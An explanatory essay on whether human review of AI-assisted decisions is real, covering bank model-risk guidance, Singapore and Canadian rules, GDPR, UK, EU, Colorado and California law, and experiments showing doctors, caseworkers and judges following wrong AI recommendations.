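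Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the person helps train the system or decide real cases. If she is deciding real cases, a buyer or regulator should ask what effect she has on them and what evidence shows it. They conclude that if she has no evident effect, the claim is probably humanwashing.

They argue their case without measuring how common the practice is. Their request for evidence matters more than their objection to the metaphor. An insurer could meet Baum and Laux's definition of a person in the loop and still have no evidence that its doctor ever prevents a wrong refusal. The request can be unfair to a reviewer who rarely changes anything because the recommendations are nearly always right. Planting known errors among the recommendations she reviews, as in Green's experiments, would distinguish her from a reviewer who approves everything.

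### How banks check their models

Large banks have practised a form of institutional oversight for years, because a faulty model can cost them a lot of money. The current American guidance is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued on 17 April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011.

Suppose a bank builds a model that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank first enters the model in an inventory of all the models it uses or is developing, with enough detail for someone to understand the risks. The bank can then see, for instance, that three departments rely on models that use the same doubtful income data.

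Other experts then validate the model, generally before its first use. They examine its assumptions and data, and compare its predictions with what happened. The regulators call this critical review "effective challenge". Those who do it need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

Comparing predictions with outcomes across many cases can expose an error that a single reviewer would not see. Suppose the model predicts that 4% of 2,000 borrowers, or 80 people, will default within a year. If 140 default, the excess is almost seven standard deviations, far too large to be chance if the defaults are independent. A loan officer who handles 40 of these borrowers would see about three defaults instead of the predicted one or two, and would have no reason to suspect an error. The validators would still have to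 find out whether the model was wrong from the start or a recession had made many people default at once.

Validation can lead a bank to limit a model's use, for example by allowing it for small loans but not for mortgages. If the bank urgently needs a model before the validators have finished, the regulators suggest restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Banks also check models they buy by studying the design and performance and monitoring the results, even if the vendor withholds the code.

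Many large banks have a committee of senior staff that reads the validators' findings and can reject a model. The American guidance does not call for one. The 2011 version said that control staff should have the authority to restrict the use of models, whereas the new version refers more loosely to the influence to effect change. It also says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. This is sensible, but a rigorous validator who reports to the head of lending may still struggle to stop a profitable model.

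The guidance is weak in other ways. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they may still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. A bank that uses a language model to read applications and recommend refusals must therefore work out its own suitable controls. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

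### Singapore's broader rules

In *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, Tan (2026) reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued the guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and every form of AI. MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on whether AI agents need additional guidance.

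None of this is in force yet. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the requirements for oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027, and those for life-cycle controls start a year later. Under the draft version, as described by Fintech News Singapore, boards and senior managers would set up the framework, and staff would keep an inventory and rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. Riskier uses would need stronger controls, including testing, monitoring and human oversight. Human oversight was among the draft's life-cycle controls, so institutions probably have until October 2028 to arrange it.

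It makes sense to rate systems by reliance, but doing so could reopen the loophole that Green describes. An insurer might give its agent a low rating because a doctor signs every refusal, then use that rating to justify testing it less. A regulator could prevent this by asking for evidence that the doctor's review works before accepting it as a reason for a lower rating.

CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that financial institutions in Singapore will be accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if someone else develops or operates it. A lender, for example, could not answer a complaint by blaming its supplier.

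### Canada's impact levels

Canada combines institutional checks with a human decision-maker. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, applies to federal departments. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire about the system, its data and the decisions it affects, and the score puts the system at one of four impact levels. In the 2021 version that Green surveyed, which the government has since amended, the requirements increased with the impact level.

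| Level | Likely effect of the decisions | Peer review | Final decision | Special approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, and brief | Not required | The system may make it | None |
| II | Moderate and short-term | At least one expert review | The system may make it | None |
| III | High and hard to reverse | At least one expert review | A person must make it | The department's most senior official |
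| IV | Very high and irreversible | Usually at least two | A person must make it | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

At the top two levels, the Directive also required specific points during the process at which a person could intervene. The peer reviewer could be a government expert, a university expert or a contractor.

At levels III and IV, someone senior had to approve the system before it could run. This goes further than the American banking guidance. But Green counts the Directive among the policies that rely on human discretion, because it requires a person to make the final decision without requiring evidence that the person improves it. The department also answers the questionnaire itself, so one that understates the effects of its decisions can end up at level II, where it needs neither a human decision-maker nor senior approval.

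### What a committee cannot see

A committee that approves a system can't tell which people its errors will harm. An insurer's committee might reasonably approve an agent that extracts the treatment history correctly in 99% of old claims, but it won't know which patient in 100 will have the wrong history. Someone has to open that patient's file to catch the error.

Committees also defer to vendors, much as reviewers defer to software. The vendor knows the product best and may refuse to disclose how it works, and managers may already have announced the purchase by the time a committee meets. Hospitals adopted Watson for Oncology, which carried IBM's name, and careful testing seemed less urgent because doctors were expected to catch its mistakes. Outside experts can't help if the institution limits their involvement. According to TechDispatch, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review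 Ofqual's grading algorithm but was met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. The algorithm later gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

Green demands experimental proof that review by individuals works, but offers little evidence that committees and public meetings stop bad systems more reliably. By his own standard, a legislature should test institutional review too, for example by finding out how often a council or model committee rejects a system and whether the systems it approves perform as the applicants promised.

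Supporters of institutional oversight can reply that an organisation needs both institutional and individual review because they catch different errors. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect to investigate with the help of a tool that predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. An evaluation that Green cites as an exception to his argument found that the staff overrode many of the tool's errors. They knew what the caller had said about the family, which a committee approving the tool in advance could not have known.

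An external audit of VioGén, the system Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. No officer could have discovered this from her own files, and each acceptance might have looked reasonable by itself. The figure does not prove that officers had stopped using their own judgment, since they might have reached the same conclusions independently. An auditor could test this by having some officers record their own assessments before seeing the system's, which TechDispatch suggests considering.

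The levels also depend on each other for information. Green wants agencies to track overrides after adopting a system, mainly to check for racial disparities. The same records can also reveal technical faults. If several doctors override the insurer's agent because it missed scanned letters from physiotherapists, a supervisor who reads their reasons can suspend automatic refusals and have an engineer repair the scanner software. That would also protect patients whose doctors had not noticed the problem.

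## What the law counts as real human review

Supervisors can use records of overrides to find faults in a system, and courts and regulators can use them to work out whether anyone really reviewed a case. In Europe, Britain and some American states, an applicant who is refused a job or a loan often has more rights if a machine made the decision than if a person did. Lawmakers have therefore had to define how much a person must do before a decision counts as human.

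Suppose 180 people apply for a job as a transport planner. The employer uses a vendor's software that scores each applicant out of 100 and recommends rejecting anyone below 60. One man scores 41 because the software did not recognise his foreign diploma. The recruiter sees his name, his score and a link to his CV. She has had an hour's training on the software and may advance any applicant. She confirms the rejection after 20 seconds without opening the CV. At that pace, she could process all 180 applications in an hour.

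She is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, because the rejection would not go out without her click. Most of the laws below require more, but they differ on what she should have done, who has to prove it, and what the applicant gets if she didn't do it.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Although worded as a right, it works as a ban that applies even if the person does not invoke it. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, the company must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR's preamble lists online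 recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision.

In guidelines finalised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, under which the employer could avoid the article with a single click. The guidelines require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

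The recruiter has the authority to change the decision, but her competence is doubtful after an hour's training, and she considered almost none of the data. The rejection was therefore probably automated in the legal sense, so the employer needs one of the three exceptions. Under the guidelines, automated sifting may be necessary when a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications, but a company with 180 could have staff read them. Consent is a weak basis too, since an applicant may fear that he won't get the job if he refuses.

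The guidelines do not set a minimum time for human review. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm that an applicant for a driving job has no licence, but not to judge whether a foreign diploma is equivalent to a local one.

### When the score is the decision

In case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union went further. A lender had refused a loan to a German applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

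The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left without an explanation. SCHUFA could have refused to give one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

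This matters for the recruiter because, if she relies heavily on the score, the automated decision has already been made when she clicks, and her click does not make it human. The court was dealing with a credit agency responsible for its own scoring, whereas a recruitment vendor often processes data on the employer's behalf. In that case the duties would fall mainly on the employer, but the court's reasoning about the score could still apply.

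The judgment does not define "draws strongly". According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost all consumer loan applicants with poor scores. A regulator could look for the same pattern in the recruiter's files. But, as with VioGén, a high rate of agreement would not prove that she had stopped judging for herself. The regulator would also need to know what she looked at.

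### Uber's drivers

Drivers from Britain and Portugal challenged Uber's decisions to close their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber's software had flagged the drivers, and Uber said that employees on a specialist risk team then investigated and made the decisions. In 2021, a district court in Amsterdam accepted that this was enough human involvement.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that Article 22 applied because the employees' part had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and they had not spoken to the drivers before ending their access to work.

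The two courts disagreed more about how much evidence Uber had to produce than about the law. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies, and a general description of a review process did not satisfy the appeal court. An employer defending the 20-second rejection would have the same difficulty. It could produce a policy that recruiters must use their judgement and a log of the recruiter's click, but neither is evidence that the recruiter assessed this applicant.

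Under the ruling, it also matters whether the reviewer heard from the person affected. If the recruiter had phoned the applicant, he could have told her about the diploma. Hardly any employer will phone 180 people, but ending someone's livelihood on suspicion of fraud is more serious than declining to interview him, so courts can reasonably expect more work before that decision.

### Britain since February 2026

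Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and then rewrote its rules on automated decisions. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. She describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

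Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", as quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which includes scoring a person's suitability for a job. Article 22B keeps stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Article 22C requires the organisation to tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so a future government could narrow or widen the test without a new act of Parliament.

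The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance about these articles between 31 March and 29 May 2026. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, says the draft reinforces the ICO's long-standing view of meaningful involvement. In earlier AI guidance, the ICO expected reviewers to weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider the available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. The recruiter would fail this test for the same reasons as under the European guidelines.

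The draft defines "decision" broadly, according to the law firm Wiggin, but excludes systems that only apply rules a person has already set. Inside Privacy gives the example of a system that accepts or declines payment cards by type. An employer's online form that rejects everyone without a driving licence might fall outside the articles for the same reason, even if the rule is unjustified. The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit, so British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it.

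A British employer that fails the test has not necessarily broken the law. According to Chambers, a legal directory, the employer can either accept that its process lacks meaningful human involvement and provide the safeguards, or redesign the process so that a person is meaningfully involved. The first option may take much less time. Reading all 180 applications for five minutes each would take 15 hours. If nine rejected applicants asked for a review, nine 20-minute reviews would take three hours. This option would also be more honest than the 20-second click, as long as rejected applicants learned about the software and their right to a review.

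Many British employers do not seem to have made this choice clearly. According to Mondaq, the ICO reviewed how some of them used automation in hiring and found that they needed more consistent human involvement, more transparency and better bias monitoring. The ICO now expects employers to test their tools regularly, review them for bias every month, and tell candidates they can challenge a decision and ask for human review. A draft ICO impact assessment (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

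As under the European GDPR, the employer must be able to show that it complied, but somebody has to ask it to. An applicant who receives an email from a named recruiter has no reason to think that software rejected him. The Joint Committee on Human Rights warned about this lack of awareness.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates the system and the employer's arrangements for overseeing it, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Some listed systems can be exempt from the high-risk rules if they only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people, so a developer whose software profiles candidates could not avoid the rules by calling its score a preliminary step.

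Article 14(4) contains the powers to override an output and to stop the system. It also requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly.

Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. An employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. For recruitment, the EU has postponed these duties and those in Article 14 from August 2026 to December 2027.

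Most of these provisions concern what the recruiter is able to do and do not expressly require her to open each CV. If the software shows her its limits and lets her reverse a rejection, the provider may have met Article 14 even if she never reverses one. California's AB 1979 has a similar weakness, since it protects a clinician's ability to exercise judgement. The employer is more exposed under Article 26. If it schedules 180 reviews an hour, it can hardly argue that it gave her the support to oversee the system, and a regulator could show this from the schedule and logs without examining individual rejections.

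Article 14(5) is stricter, but it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. These areas include some of the settings where a false match does the most harm.

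A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to make the same errors. Suppose each reviewer catches 40% of false matches. If their errors are independent, at least one reviewer will catch 64% of false matches (1 − 0.6²). If both rely on the same blurred photograph and know the system's confidence score, they will tend to miss the same ones, and the figure could stay close to 40%. The requirement to verify "separately" reduces this risk, but both reviewers would still be relying on the same photograph.

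### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies based on how much the technology influences a decision, rather than how involved a person is. It covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision in fields such as employment, lending, insurance and health care. The technology's output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The bill's duties begin on 1 January 2027.

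An applicant would struggle to prove this, because the employer has nearly all the evidence. The state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that put the burden of proof on the employer. Staney (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. If a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision, the law presumes that the output materially influenced the decision.

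The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. Relevant evidence includes whether she:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct her own review;
- had expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts. In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it if it has evidence of her review. The employer cannot rebut it if she simply picks whoever the software ranked first and considers no other information. The same is true for the recruiter who never opened the CV.

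The rebuttal does not match the statute exactly. A manager can spend an hour on each candidate and still use a score of 91 to choose between two she likes equally. The score then affected the outcome, but the evidence of her careful review may persuade the attorney general that it did not. Disagreement with the software is also imperfect evidence of judgement. It shows that the manager did not follow the output automatically in that case, but if employers start counting disagreements, recruiters can produce them by advancing a few low scorers at random.

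Businesses object that the presumption covers too much. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce about the October draft, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to narrow the presumption to the statutory standard. The objection has some merit, because a recruiter may see a score and ignore it. But only she and her employer could know that, so it seems reasonable to ask them for the evidence. Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months to comply. The state had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw pointed out that this policy would not bind the state.

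The 20-second rejection will still be legal once the law applies. The employer should have given notice beforehand that it uses the software, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of the rejection, the employer must explain the software's role in plain language and tell the applicant how to get more information, correct his data and ask for a human review. It has 15 days to answer a request for more information. Staney reports that if he asks for a review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, without help from AI.

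The statute defines this later review much more fully than the first one. The reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must consider the primary evidence available, here the CV and the diploma, and must not default to the software's output. She also needs enough information to understand the software's purpose, limits, categories of input and main factors. She would very probably read the applicant's diploma. However, the employer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a large employer that rejects thousands of applicants may argue that it could not afford a review for each of them.

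The statute also does not cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, as long as they do not produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. But if the software had not scored the applicant but had written a half-page profile that omitted his diploma, the recruiter might have rejected him just as quickly, and the employer would have a good argument that the law did not apply.

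Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. Staney reports that a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. Colorado's presumption is the most detailed answer to the problem of people approving AI recommendations without really reviewing them, but no court has yet applied it to such a case.

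### California's two sets of rules

California does have rules for hiring, in its privacy regulations. From January 2027, these cover technology that makes a significant decision without "human involvement". According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires a reviewer to understand what the output means and how to use it, examine it alongside other relevant information, and be free to decide differently as a result. The recruiter does not meet the second requirement because she analysed nothing.

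An employer large enough to fall under the state's privacy law would then have to give applicants a notice and access to information about the decision. It would also have to offer a way to opt out or a human appeal, except for some tools that assess only an applicant's ability to do the job and do not unlawfully discriminate. A small firm with the same software and recruiter might have no duties under these regulations. Colorado has no such exclusion for small organisations.

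Governor Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. It would apply if the recruiter worked in personnel and spent 20 seconds confirming that a warehouse worker should lose her job because software had rated her too slow. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, under which an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision, and it may not use the system's output if the reviewer cannot corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

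Corroboration is a more definite task than "meaningful" review. The manager has to find something that supports the rating, such as a supervisor's evaluation, the personnel file or the worker's output. Looking at the score alone for twenty seconds would not be enough. But the statute lets her corroborate the decision with the same data the system used. If a faulty scanner failed to record a third of the worker's parcels, the manager could check the scanner log, find that it matches the rating, and uphold a rating that is wrong.

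Once a worker shows that her employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The statute does not define "primarily", so many disputes will probably be about what it means. A large employer might find it cheaper to pay the civil penalty of $500 per violation than to review decisions carefully, though courts can also order other remedies. A union contract can waive the law if the waiver is clear and the contract itself protects workers from algorithmic management.

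### The tests side by side

Colorado has two rows because its test for the original decision differs from its test for a review that the applicant requests.

| Law | Authority | Competence | Time | Information | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | To change the decision | Required | Not specified | All relevant data | The organisation must show that it complied |
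| UK Articles 22A–22D, on the ICO's view | To reject the recommendation | Required | Not specified | The input data and other relevant factors | The organisation must show that it complied |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | To override or reverse the output | Competence and training | Necessary support, but no set time | The system's abilities and limits, and how to interpret its output | No presumption about individual decisions; providers and deployers keep records for regulators |
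| Colorado, original decision | To conduct her own review | Expertise in the subject | What is reasonably necessary | Substantial information besides the output | The employer, if the reviewer saw the output |
| Colorado, review on request | To approve, change or override | Training | The employer has 45 days to finish | Primary evidence and the main factors behind the output | No presumption; the employer must keep records for three years |
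| California privacy regulations | To make or change the decision | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Not specified | The output and other relevant information | No presumption |
| California SB 947 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | The system's data or other supporting information | The employer, once the worker shows that it used a system |

Authority is the easiest requirement for an employer to meet, because one line in a job description can grant it. Giving reviewers more time costs money, and only Colorado's test considers how much time a reviewer had for the original decision. Elsewhere, a regulator has to infer from a short review that the reviewer could not have considered the evidence.

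### What the applicant loses when the review is real

Suppose the recruiter does everything these laws require. She has long experience of hiring planners, and she opens the CV and spends ten minutes on it. But partly because she has also seen the score of 41, she mistakes the foreign diploma for a short course, and she rejects the applicant.

In Europe, Article 22 would probably no longer apply, unless he could show that she drew strongly on the score. In Britain, he would lose the right to human intervention under Article 22C. In California, the software would fall outside the privacy regulations. In Colorado, the employer could use her ten minutes to rebut the presumption. If it succeeded, it would not owe him an explanation of the software's role or a second review. He would have more of these rights if she had spent 20 seconds.

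One can defend this result, but the defence depends on careful review removing the software's influence, and it may only make that influence harder to detect. The argument is that job applicants have never had a general right to a second opinion when a person rejects them, and it would be odd to create one merely because the recruiter glanced at a software score. Employers also need an incentive to pay people to review applications properly.

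The AI Act avoids part of the problem because its duties depend on the use of the system. The employer must tell the applicant about the software even if a conscientious recruiter makes the decision, and the applicant may be entitled to an explanation of its role. The Act does not entitle him to a new decision. He can still request his data under the GDPR, have factual errors corrected and bring a discrimination claim if he has grounds for one, but none of these obliges the employer to have someone else look at the diploma.

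## Whether professionals notice wrong recommendations

The laws on human review require a competent person with time and authority, on the assumption that such a person will usually notice when the software is wrong. An employer can seldom check this assumption from its own files, because it rarely learns which of its decisions were mistakes. Researchers can check it by giving professionals wrong recommendations on cases with known answers.

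### A heart-sound AI that stopped working

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November, reports a trial in which 48 participants were asked to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Eighteen were final-year medical students and the rest were practising doctors. The researchers told them that the AI helping them had been 96% accurate in tests, but had edited its recommendations so that nine were right in the first ten recordings, six in the second ten, five in the third and none in the last. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different heartbeat, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

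Accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so 58% is the share of the AI's errors that participants caught. Half the recordings were normal, so random guessing would have scored 50% on average. Anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by reversing its recommendations.

The recordings don't seem to have become harder. Half the participants classified each one alone before they saw the AI's answer, and their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly, although they heard the same sounds and saw the same mismatched pictures. After the first block, the AI's advice made the participants' final answers less accurate than these unaided ones.

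Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Among those who answered first, confidence in their own unaided answers fell sooner than trust in the AI, though those answers were no worse than before. The researchers tentatively suggest that a doctor who keeps disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system may start to doubt herself instead of the system.

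Many of the participants had little experience, and only about one in nine worked in cardiology, but Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference to the results. The speed of the failure is a bigger problem for applying the results to hospitals, because few real systems go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and many fail gradually or only for certain patients. A collapse should be easier to notice than a slow decline, but the participants had only ten recordings at each level to notice it, whereas a hospital doctor might have months.

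### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

Doctors may also learn from their patients' outcomes that a system is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, *PLOS Digital Health*, July 2026) tested this with people recruited online who said they worked as doctors. Each treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, using a drug still under development. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as not very sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. After each decision, the doctor saw whether the patient recovered.

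In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients who got the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who did not, whatever their label. The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the favourable label and 56% of the others. If they had treated both groups at the higher rate, about ten more of each doctor's patients would have received the drug and about five more would have recovered.

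In the second experiment, the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 doctors still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled as sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for patients labelled as sensitive and 47 for the others, when the correct rating was zero for both. The average doctor had evidence that the drug was useless, having left about 25 patients untreated and seen roughly 18 of them recover.

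It was reasonable for the doctors to follow the labels at first, because they knew nothing else about each patient and nobody had told them whether the AI was validated or experimental. It is more worrying that they kept following the labels through 60 patients. In the first experiment, the doctors' stated opinions of the AI's reliability did not predict how closely they followed it. An insurer that surveys its doctors about their trust in the agent may therefore learn little about how they use it.

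### Caseworkers, recruiters and bail judges

The pattern holds outside medicine, though the evidence is thinner. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, asked 125 caseworkers at nonprofits in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamp rules. Thirty-one worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers set the share of correct suggestions, from 53% to 100%.

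Caseworkers who worked alone got 75% of the easy questions right, but those who saw a wrong suggestion got about 30% right. That estimate is based on only four questions. Across all 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 38% to about 19%.

The caseworkers also rejected good advice. Even when the chatbot was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04), and they agreed with poor chatbots about as often as with good ones. In signal detection terms, they lacked sensitivity, so making them more suspicious would have led them to accept less bad advice but reject more good advice.

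These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims. They cover many programmes, and only 4% said they were very familiar with the material. The researchers had also asked them not to look anything up. An official who specialises in food stamps and can consult the manual would probably follow fewer wrong suggestions.

In the European Commission's experiment with recruiters and lenders, professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports that those who used the discriminatory system had been told that it took account of gender and nationality and might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much weight it gave to each, so participants could have objected to the bias without having to detect it themselves.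 But their pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed, and following the discriminatory model may have looked profitable because it predicted performance better than the fair one, with about 92% accuracy against 85% in lending.

Judges may follow a recommendation they doubt to avoid blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared real bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges risking less blame for a bad outcome if they followed the recommendation. The study measures influence and does not show that the recommendations were wrong. If this explanation is right, paying closer attention would not be enough to make a judge who fears blame override a recommendation.

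### Three per cent or thirty-five

Published rates of automation bias vary widely, partly because researchers divide by different totals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the highest rates. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

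Other researchers have used a real model's own mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each, then showed them a language model's answers with sources and let them revise their own. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* did something similar with doctors who classified deposits in neck arteries from written reports.

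| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | Wrong ratings by inexperienced radiologists when the suggestion was wrong | 80% |
| The same | Wrong ratings by very experienced radiologists when the suggestion was wrong | 55% |
| Carotid plaque study | Junior doctors' readings that were right without AI and wrong with it, out of all their readings | 4.1% (33 of 800) |
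| Chanda and colleagues | Right answers that became wrong, out of all decisions | 3.1% (23 of 736) |
| The same | Right answers the doctor gave up, out of the cases where the doctor was right and the model wrong | 35% (17 of 48) |

The last two rows come from the same doctors on the same day. The 3% figure includes hundreds of decisions in which the model was right or the doctor was already wrong, so bad advice could not have replaced a correct answer. This figure will fall as models improve, even if doctors get no better at resisting the remaining errors. A hospital might reasonably quote it to describe the overall risk. But the other figure is more relevant to a patient whose recommendation is wrong, because a doctor who starts with the correct answer then has roughly a one-in-three chance of abandoning it.

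These doctors kept their own correct answer in 31 of the 48 cases, and the model's help raised their overall accuracy. The radiologists did much worse, perhaps because they had just seen the system be right ten times in a row, or because they saw its suggestion before forming their own answer.

### Why errors get past a reviewer

Accurate systems give reviewers little practice at finding errors. Suppose the insurer's agent is wrong in 1% of its refusals and the doctor reviews 50 a day. She sees an error every other day on average, and usually nobody tells her if she misses it, so her experience suggests that the agent is right. Wrong recommendations were far more common in most of the experiments, so the results may understate how much people miss when errors are rare. The caseworker study is an exception, because 51 of its participants saw at most two wrong suggestions in 45. They accepted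 advice at much the same rate as participants with worse chatbots, which is some evidence that the rarity of errors doesn't fully explain why people miss them.

Workload also affects how much professionals rely on AI recommendations. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research in aviation, medicine and the armed forces that treats automation bias as a shortage of attention, in which people skip their own check most often when they have a lot to think about. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and again two weeks later with an AI. Half the images had a time limit. Wrong advice overturned correct estimates at a rate of about 7%, and the time limit did not raise that rate. But under time pressure the experts relied on the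 AI more and made larger mistakes. More experienced experts relied on it less.

The same experiment measured anchoring, the influence of a number or verdict on a person's later judgement. The AI's estimate influenced experts' final answers almost as much as their own earlier estimates did. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, lists several studies that found judges are prone to anchoring even without computers. If the insurer's screen opens with "refuse", that word may affect how the doctor reads the sixty pages that follow.

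Language models write fluent, confident prose, which can make a wrong answer look researched. The dermatology doctors gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the model's wrong answer, but in only two of 25 when they saw no such support. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an American public defender describes a similar problem with legal research tools that cite real cases for principles those cases do not contain. Looking up the citations would have exposed the Quebec arbitrator's invented authorities, but a lawyer has to read the cases to catch these errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluency itself increases automation bias but found no study that tested this directly.

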